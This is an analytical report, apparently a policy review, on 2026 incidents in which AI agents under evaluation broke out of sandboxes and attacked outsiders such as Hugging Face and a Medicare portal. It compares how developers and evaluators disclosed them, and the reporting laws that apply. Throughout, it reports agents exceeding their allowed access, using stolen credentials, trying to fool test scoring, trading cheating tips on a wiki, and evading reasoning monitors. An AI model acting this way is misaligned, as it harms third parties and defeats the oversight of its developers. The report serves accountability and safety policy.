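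By default, a test now runs in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. Before a run, the evaluator has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The evaluator also confirms that the task has a solution. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator are to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope.

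Prompt wording has changed too. Evaluators should now phrase a boundary as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a fact about the environment. If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but a statement that the model has no internet access would be false and would mislead it.

Anthropic's own experiments suggest that such instructions alone provide weak protection. The company replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. The original run lasted 1,881 actions. A rule given at the start might work better than these results imply, since it could keep the model from starting on a harmful course, but an evaluator would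 be unwise to rely on it hours into a test.

One type of monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic asks evaluators to watch network activity as well as the model's thinking. This is sensible because a connection to a real server is visible even if the model's reasoning treats the server as simulated.

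The new practices leave most of the checking to the evaluator. Anthropic promised in July to do "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors, but the practices it published in August do not cover how it will confirm that an evaluator has kept its commitments, or who must warn victims. OpenAI came closer to addressing the question of warnings when it promised to review its own arrangements for outside testing, including how it sets conditions for stopping a test and how the parties notify each other of incidents.

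Anthropic has separately begun to embed some evaluators in the company. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Unlike a vendor working from its own premises, embedded evaluators could see how a developer supervises its outside tests. Anthropic noted in September that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report their findings.

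### METR's security breaches and its search of past tests

Responsibility is clearer for METR's two security incidents of 2026, the stolen access key and the exposed evaluation data, because both began with METR's own software. But the theft lasted longer than it might have because the developer offered no spending limit for that kind of key, so METR could not have set one even if it had thought to.

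The app that leaked the key in March ran on the researcher's personal cloud server, outside METR's infrastructure. METR cut off the researcher's access, replaced the credentials on the server and notified the developer that had donated the credits. Calif, a security consultancy, checked the findings and independently assessed the damage. METR then tightened its rules on keeping its credentials and data on outside machines, required a security review before researchers put applications online, and added spending alerts where it could.

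After a tip-off in May, METR turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated what the attackers had accessed. A few days later it restored the faulty part of its website without noticing the bug. METR now keeps its public applications on separate systems from its internal ones, so that a mistake in one should not expose the other. It has also hired a security lead and now monitors its keys for unusual use. Before publishing its account, METR showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes in response. Readers cannot tell what those changes were, although METR still disclosed several embarrassing mistakes.

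Those breaches involved outsiders attacking METR. METR also did an initial scan of its past evaluations to find out whether agents in its own tests had attacked outsiders. It reported at the end of August that it had no evidence of any agent hacking a third party, and promised a more detailed update soon. It did not say how many runs it had scanned or how it had scanned them. By comparison, Anthropic went on to search about 481 million transcripts and had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It then reported that it had found no further case as serious as the first four.

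## Who disclosed sooner and more fully, evaluators or developers?

Neither group was consistently faster. AISI published its account seven days after noticing its incident, and Anthropic published six days after finding its own. OpenAI took one day to announce that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. In another case, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australians learned of this from their prime minister, at least six weeks after OpenAI knew. METR, an evaluator, described its two security breaches five to six months after the first.

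The organisations differed more in how long they took to notice. AISI needed three days and Anthropic about three months.

### The dates compared

All dates are in 2026, and the Medicare row uses Australian time.

| Case | First event | Discovery | Containment | Victims told | Authorities told | Public disclosure | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | Not stated (AISI is a government body) | 4 August | 4 August |
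| Anthropic with Irregular | April | 23–24 July | 23 July | 27 July (two of three) | Not stated | 30 July | September |
| OpenAI with Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 19–20 July | 20 July (it already knew) | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 26 August |
| OpenAI with Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | Portal closed by 24 September | 10 September | 19 September | 24 September, by the prime minister | Government documents, 23 November |
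| METR's security breaches | March | No date given | No date given | No date given | Not stated | 31 August | 31 August |

The next table gives the gaps in days. Anthropic dated its earliest incident only to April, so its figures are ranges. METR's figures are also ranges. The Hugging Face row counts the days until OpenAI's own disclosure.

| Case | First event to discovery | Discovery to disclosure | First event to disclosure |
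|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Anthropic with Irregular | 85–114 | 6 | 91–120 |
| OpenAI with Hugging Face | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| OpenAI with Medicare | At most 54 | At least 43 | 97 |
| METR's security breaches | Unknown | Unknown | 153–183 |

The time from event to discovery mostly reflects how well an organisation monitors its tests. The time from discovery to disclosure is a better measure of openness, because an organisation can't disclose an incident it hasn't discovered. By that measure, AISI and Anthropic were about equally open. For the victims, the total time from event to disclosure matters most, because an intruder may have their passwords throughout. Anthropic's total would look worse if the table included its fourth incident, which went unnoticed for at least six months.

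METR did not say when it discovered that the key had been stolen. The thief took the key in March and used it for three weeks, so METR probably knew by late April and waited at least four months to publish. Its post describes its security measures as they stood on 30 July, which suggests that the text was largely ready a month before it appeared. The delay did less damage than it would have in the other cases, because METR was the victim of the attack rather than its source.

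### Hugging Face spoke first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and spread through several clusters of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know that the agents belonged to a developer that was testing them. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

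The developer did not know this either. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. During the investigation, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

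Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that two people close to the investigation gave Reuters an earlier date. They said OpenAI realised on 16 July, after Hugging Face's post, that its agent was the source. If they were right, OpenAI took five days to disclose, not one. On either date, Hugging Face had contained the attack before OpenAI noticed its own part in it, as iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* also reported.

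The gap also depends on what counts as discovery. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation that later led to the break-in. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded a shared software server, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed that route and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

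It would be unfair to use 27 June in the table, because OpenAI could not have disclosed the break-in before it happened. But stopping the run that day might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July outage had not understood how significant the agents' messages were.

### What OpenAI later corrected or added

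OpenAI (2026) called its first statement, on 21 July, preliminary, and later changed several parts of it. OpenAI initially attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it said the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The correction was commercially useful because OpenAI was then seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model, as Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) noted.

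The list of victims also grew after the first statement, which named only Hugging Face. On 28 July an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed to reporters that an OpenAI agent had also hacked one of its customers. In an update dated the same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations.

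On 5 August, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference about the agents' message board, the outage in early July and the internal investigation that followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). So OpenAI took two weeks to tell the public that, before the attack, it had known of serious misbehaviour in the same evaluation.

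The published explanation of the agents' motive also changed. In July, OpenAI wrote that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test. In August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI accepted in its August post that most of the agents already had the correct answer.

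The first statement also credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. That was accurate about the 19 July alert, but the alert concerned the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own network, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI used evidence from Hugging Face to connect that activity to the attack.

OpenAI's full report followed on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had released a 23-page post-mortem four weeks earlier, when OpenAI added only seven bullet points to its original post. OpenAI had contributed to the post-mortem, so some of OpenAI's evidence became public before its own report did. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's 37-page report notably less technical than Hugging Face's. It contained no code and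 omitted the prompt OpenAI had given the agents, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI had told the agents to leave third parties alone.

### The Medicare breach

The Medicare case began with a research task, not a hacking test. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal for aggregate figures. In the early hours of 19 June, it got behind the portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI and the government found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

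Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach after searching billions of past evaluation and training runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, about a "security vulnerability". The email went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials heard nine days after the email arrived.

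Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach on 24 September after a call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

He was right about the delay, but OpenAI was not responsible for all of it. OpenAI took 29 of the 43 days between its internal record and the announcement to send the email. The agency took the other 14 to find the message, check it and inform ministers. Some secrecy in those two weeks was reasonable, because publicising a flaw before the owner has fixed it helps other attackers. The government also wanted to control the timing. The documents show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

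OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the affected agency, disclosed a file write that its public account left out. Albanese said that the agent had written files to a government server. On the day he spoke, Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) observed that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate this. But OpenAI had told Services Australia in its email of 10 September that the model had created "a small test file" and read it back.

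Press reports also disagreed about the date of the breach. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News gave 18 July, which would have shortened the delay by a month. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* gave 18 June, which fits the tabled documents after allowing for the time difference. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other Australian government systems may have been affected.

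### OpenAI's later batches of cases

While Services Australia was still investigating, OpenAI started publishing other cases in groups. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company released six cases on 16 September, along with a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, models in these cases hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online.

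OpenAI published a third batch on 16 October, with four cases involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. By then OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Publishing regular batches is better than disclosing nothing, but other developers and evaluators have little chance to avoid the same mistake when a critical case is disclosed months late.

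### Which accounts were most complete?

AISI's first account was the most complete of the five. On the day it disclosed the incident, AISI published a technical report with the number of runs, the number of unsanctioned actions and the names of the two models responsible. AISI had told GitHub before publishing, and it admitted that it had helped cause the incident.

Anthropic came close to full disclosure. It gave the number of runs it had searched, named two of the three models and described the third as an internal research model. It also admitted failings of its own and told two of its three victims before publishing. But in September it had to add the deleted records and revise its view of how far the models were at fault.

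OpenAI was frank about its missed warnings, but only in August. METR and Redwood Research gave the most precise count of the agents involved, about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face. METR was also frank about its own mistakes but gave fewer dates than anyone else.

Most later revisions made an incident look worse, with more victims, more damage or earlier warnings than first reported. OpenAI's correction about the pre-release model was an exception. Early accounts will be incomplete, and waiting for a complete one would leave other organisations exposed to the same fault. Readers should still treat the damage in a first disclosure as a minimum.

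None of the organisations released a full set of raw records with its first account, so outsiders had to trust their summaries. Anthropic promised one lightly redacted transcript within a week and withheld the rest to protect the victims. AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to release redacted records of its agents' actions. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts and quoted short excerpts in its August post. These records need redacting because they can contain working passwords and methods of attack, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI left out its prompt.

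### Are public evaluators more open?

The record of the AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some support to the idea that evaluators disclose sooner and more fully than developers. AISI published quickly, gave numbers and criticised itself. It also had less to lose than a developer, because it sells no model and its job is to find bad behaviour. Its staff presented the incident partly as a success in that job, calling it "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover".

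But AISI is the only public evaluator in the comparison, and it probably couldn't have kept the incident quiet, because its agents had acted in public on GitHub. Its review of past tests has been much slower, and nobody outside was waiting for the results. The American institute isn't a useful comparison because it had stopped publishing its research.

Private evaluators were slower to disclose than AISI. Irregular described its part only after its customers had disclosed theirs, and METR waited months, so being an evaluator does not by itself make an organisation quick to disclose.

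How visible an incident already was to outsiders explains the pattern better. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on it when OpenAI admitted its role, and the government that suffered the Medicare breach made it public. The best example of voluntary disclosure came from a developer, Anthropic. Neither of the two victims it first reached had noticed anything, so it could probably have kept those intrusions quiet for much longer. OpenAI also volunteered at least one case. On 20 July, it described a model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

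### Incidents that nobody has disclosed

Five cases are too few for firm conclusions, and they are not independent of one another. Hugging Face's investigation helped OpenAI recognise its own agents. OpenAI's announcement then prompted Anthropic's search, which exposed the fault at Irregular. AISI found its incident independently, but published after two developers had made similar admissions, which probably made its own less damaging. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion in July, several of these incidents might still be unknown.

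OpenAI's agents spent about two months swapping tips on cheating in evaluations on DseWiki, a German programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective counted roughly 17,000 posts on the site and published their findings on 4 September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

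*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the episode for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the episode. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said that it had refused to answer. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reported that OpenAI defended itself by saying the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The lack of a standard may explain uncertainty about what to publish, but it is a weak reason not to answer a direct question from legislators.

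Counting disclosures can also penalise the organisations that search hardest for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched billions of runs, and Anthropic found its fourth incident because it searched again. A company that has published no cases may have had no incidents or may never have searched for them, so OpenAI's 19 published cases do not show that it has had more incidents than such a company.

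## Does anyone have to report an incident caused by a test?

Usually no one has to report an incident caused by a test. The AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union put reporting duties on developers, not evaluators, so none of them required AISI or Irregular to report what happened in their tests. Developers have to report only a narrow range of incidents, most of which involve death, injury or very large losses. Data-breach law may have required the organisations that the models hacked to report the break-ins that began in Irregular's environment.

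The table lists the main rules as of December 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | "Critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | The same | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
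| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Serious incident" | EU AI Office and national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| EU and UK data-protection law (GDPR) | Organisation that controls the data | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data-protection regulator | 72 hours from awareness |
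| EU cybersecurity law (NIS2) | Organisations in listed sectors | Significant incident affecting their own services | National cyber authority | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then one month |
| UK network security regulations (NIS) | Essential services and some digital services | Incident with a serious effect on their own service | Sector regulator | 72 hours |
| US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Covered organisations | Substantial cyber incident | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 72 hours from reasonable belief |

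### Why California's law misses both tests

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to incidents involving models above that threshold. The law might therefore not cover a capable model that was trained more efficiently.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after a developer loses control of one, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

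Neither test fits that wording. In the AISI test, Mythos 5 deceived the maintainer of a software project, not Anthropic, and the restrictions it worked around belonged to GitHub. In the tests with Irregular, Claude broke into live databases, but Anthropic has not reported that Claude tried to deceive the company itself. Nobody was physically harmed in either case. The wording would also exclude most deception in outside evaluations, where an agent is more likely to deceive the evaluator or a stranger than the developer.

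If the incidents had qualified, Anthropic would have had to file the report. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the 15 days run from the day a developer discovers an incident, although a California State Assembly analysis had counted them from the incident. Anthropic published six days after finding its first three cases, so it would have met the deadline as enacted. If the 15 days had run from the incident, the deadline would have passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it sets no deadline for a developer that never reads its logs.

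AISI discovered its own incident, but SB 53 did not require it to tell Anthropic or California. The statute's text, as published by CounselStack, lets members of the public as well as developers use the state's reporting channel, so AISI, Irregular or the maintainer could have chosen to use it. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the law also requires a developer's report on a new model to disclose whether the developer used any third-party evaluators. That requirement does not itself oblige the evaluators to disclose anything.

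An American government institute could have to report even less. Mayer Brown notes that the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and that exclusion could cover a CAISI test that went wrong.

New York's law uses the same definition with a shorter deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run it. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, the office can write rules and approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents. These powers could eventually broaden what developers report in New York, but they would not by themselves extend the duty to evaluators.

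### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

The best-known incident of the year came from OpenAI's own test, so any duty to report it would clearly have fallen on OpenAI. But Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the company "arguably" had no such duty under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, which all define a critical safety incident the same way.

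They set aside the three categories that require harm. Under the fourth, a developer has to report an incident only if it meets every condition. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its evaluation with stolen information. But they may simply have used every available means to finish the task, and it was unclear in July whether they had hidden anything. The exception for tests designed to elicit the behaviour probably didn't apply, because OpenAI was measuring hacking ability in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company.

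The last condition was the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena doubted that a break-in with limited financial damage and no injuries showed a materially higher risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. Better hacking ability makes the possible consequences of an agent's actions more serious, but so do most improvements in AI. If that were enough, the condition would not separate reportable incidents from ordinary progress.

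METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents were mainly trying to fool the scoring. This is closer to deceiving the developer than stealing an answer key is, so it makes deception easier to argue. The finding does little to settle the question of catastrophic risk, so Arnold and Llerena's conclusion still looks right, though a little less secure.

Arnold and Llerena's objection to the law itself is more important than the verdict on this case. A developer often cannot tell whether an agent was deceptive, or whether an incident reveals a greater danger, until somebody has investigated. The law makes these findings a condition of reporting, although reports are meant to help people reach them. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event is surprising, reveals advanced ability in a dangerous field, or exposes a failure of safety or security. Both the AISI and Irregular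 incidents would easily meet that standard.

A compulsory report would also have contained little. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four items for New York. OpenAI told the public more than that in its first statement, which it later had to correct.

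Large developers can also confidentially send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. These summaries are a poor substitute for incident reports because they cover what a company thinks might happen, and a test on an evaluator's premises may not count as the developer's internal use. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* notes that from 2027 the office must also publish anonymised annual reports on critical safety incidents. Those reports may be short because the law defines such incidents so narrowly.

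### The European rules are broader

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents and possible fixes. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

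Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, adds reporting deadlines, counted from when a developer learns that its model was involved: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the remaining harms. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still binds it.

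The AISI test probably required no report under these rules either, because AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. If the malicious code had got through and damaged other people's systems, Anthropic might have had to file a report even though it did not run the test or hold the logs. The Act would not have required AISI to supply the logs.

The Irregular tests come closer to requiring a report. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records, and Mythos 5 entered another company's live database. If these were serious cybersecurity breaches, the code's five-day reporting deadline was 29 July, one day before Anthropic told the public. Anthropic did not say in its account whether it had told any authority. It is debatable whether several hundred rows of data make a breach "serious" and whether either company had any connection with the EU.

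The Act exempts research and testing of a model before it reaches the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". A test that was meant to be simulated but reached real companies by mistake does not clearly fall into either category. The exemption most plausibly covers the internal research model that scanned about 9,000 targets, because Anthropic had not released it. Yet outsiders know least about unreleased models, and developers are most likely to test them without safeguards.

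Britain has no equivalent AI law. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lacked a central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents and should not have to learn of them from the news. In July 2026 the department learned early of an incident, mainly because AISI, which had caused it, is part of the department.

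### General breach laws put the duty on the victim

Data-breach law generally puts the duty to report on the organisation responsible for the data, even if someone else caused the breach. Under the GDPR, the European data-protection law of which Britain has kept its own version, the organisation that controls personal data must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. American states have their own breach laws, which generally require the business that owns the data to give notice.

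These laws may apply to the break-ins during Irregular's tests because some of the stolen rows contained user data. But the duty to report would fall on the company that held the data, not on Anthropic, whose model took it, or Irregular, which had left the connection open. For the first two victims Anthropic reached, the 72 hours could not have started until Anthropic contacted them on 27 July. The law could not have made Anthropic or Irregular contact them sooner.

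AISI may have had no breach to report, because it has not said that its agents took anyone's personal data. It would have a duty to report if an intruder stole personal data from its own systems. METR's security failures of 2026 could have raised the question of whether METR had such a duty. An evaluator's duties are therefore clearer when somebody attacks it than when its own test leads to an attack on somebody else.

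Cyber-incident laws have the same limitation. NIS2 in the EU and the NIS regulations in Britain protect the continuity of services such as energy, transport and cloud computing, so the operator reports an attack that disrupts its service. In the United States, a 2022 law called CIRCIA requires covered organisations to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, according to the National Law Review. CISA applies the law through detailed regulations. Securities rules require listed companies to disclose material attacks on their own systems. Meta is a listed company, but its model attacked an outside service, not Meta's own systems.

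None of these laws clearly covers the AISI test, in which the agents did not disable any essential service. They would apply to the Irregular tests only if a victim was in a covered sector and suffered serious enough disruption.

### What governments ask for without requiring it

The US government became more demanding in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The State Department processed none of the applications.

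The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling developers to disclose and remedy such incidents immediately. It called this a national security obligation, but its statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The task force then warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", although it discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A developer might comply to stay on good terms with the government, but that is different from having a legal duty to report. The demand was also addressed to AI companies, and it is unclear whether it applies to a firm like Irregular.

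That month, three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) issued guidance that explicitly covers evaluators. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is aimed at organisations "training or evaluating" highly capable agents. Its ten practices are voluntary, and the last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. It also recommends giving outsiders, such as a maintainer who receives a suspicious change, a channel for reporting incidents.

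The guidance has a much broader trigger for reporting than any of the AI laws. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside is affected. These limits can be implicit. AISI's test qualifies because, although AISI had not told its agents to leave strangers alone, it clearly did not intend them to invent supporters for malicious code. The Irregular tests probably qualify too, since the guidance gives exploiting "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error" as an example.

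The agencies also define a near miss, which the laws largely ignore. Most people would call the attack that AISI's maintainer blocked a near miss, because it could have caused serious harm and did not. Under the federal guidance it was a full incident, because the agent had already broken the limits of its task. A near miss in the agencies' sense happens earlier, for instance when a tester finds that a supposedly closed network is online before any agent has used the connection. If Irregular or one of its customers had found and shared that fault in time, every developer using the environment could have checked its own tests before any break-ins. This is the best argument for reporting near misses, and Hoefer notes that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, has recommended that reporting schemes cover them.

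Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, focuses more on prevention. It covers tests of models whose safeguards have been reduced or disabled, and warns testers not to rely only on prompts or the model's own restraint. It advises them to plan their incident response, practise emergency shutdowns and use credentials they can quickly revoke. These steps would also make it easier to write a good report, because an organisation that has decided in advance who stops a test and who keeps the evidence will know more about what happened.

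Responsibility for sharing that information is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a summary of a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists information sharing as future work. It also lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, but not those of evaluators.

### What the industry does by custom

Computer security has an older custom called coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the owner privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Evaluators and developers could follow the same custom when a tested agent finds a flaw in someone's product.

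The usual way of reporting product flaws is a poor model for reporting an intrusion. An organisation whose passwords an agent has taken needs to change them at once, whereas the owner of a flawed product can often wait a few weeks to learn about the flaw. OpenAI's first message about the Medicare breach read like a flaw report, although Services Australia needed a breach notice addressed to its security staff.

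Developers have also agreed to share some information with one another. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities, though it is unclear how the members use it. Models from three of those four companies attacked outsiders from Irregular's environment. The agreement's categories do not obviously include a supplier's badly configured test network, which was what the companies most needed to tell each other about.

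METR proposed a more systematic approach in July, after the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants AI companies to log incidents routinely and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers in charge. METR had already documented 44 cases at four developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so companies would have many incidents to log. The proposal is aimed at developers, but the reasons for it apply equally to evaluators.

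### What a report on an AI agent should contain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on methods aviation investigators use to trace an accident through a chain of causes. It sorts the causes of an AI incident into three groups. System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the agent's task, tools and available information. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent notices, understands or decides, and are usually the last cause in the chain.

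AISI's incident involved system factors, contextual factors and a cognitive error. The system factors were Mythos 5's training, which may have rewarded convenient conclusions, and the software that summarised its memory, which turned real people into "personas". The contextual factors were the open internet, the missing rule and the error that made some tasks look impossible. The cognitive error was the agent's conclusion that a real maintainer was simulated. Readers would put all the blame on the model if a report gave only the cognitive error, and none if it listed only the settings.

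To test such explanations, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs (including its written reasoning where possible), documentation of the system, some access to it, and information about its tools. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack this material because companies submit information voluntarily and regard it as sensitive. They therefore separate what belongs in the report from what a company should keep for investigators who ask for it, which is a sensible way to handle passwords and methods of attack.

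Ezell and colleagues address their recommendations to developers and deployers, but in an outside test the evaluator and the developer each hold part of the evidence. If the law requires only the developer to report, the report will be incomplete unless the evaluator chooses to help.

A draft of the EU's code of practice asked for the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, but the EU had not explained how to do the analysis, according to Ezell and colleagues. The four items California asks for include neither.

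### Do short deadlines produce wrong reports?

An organisation in the middle of an incident rarely understands it, and a 72-hour deadline could lead it to report guesses as facts or to take staff away from stopping the damage. The errors in OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face attack give this objection some support.

But that statement was useful even though parts of it were wrong, because it prompted the search that exposed the fault at Irregular. If OpenAI had waited for a complete account, the other victims would have found out later.

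The usual approach is to separate the first notice from the full report. Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice when a fuller one would interfere with the response, then providing the details once the event is over. METR similarly proposes a quick, narrow inquiry before a full investigation that could take months. European law already works this way. NIS2 requires a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The AI code calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

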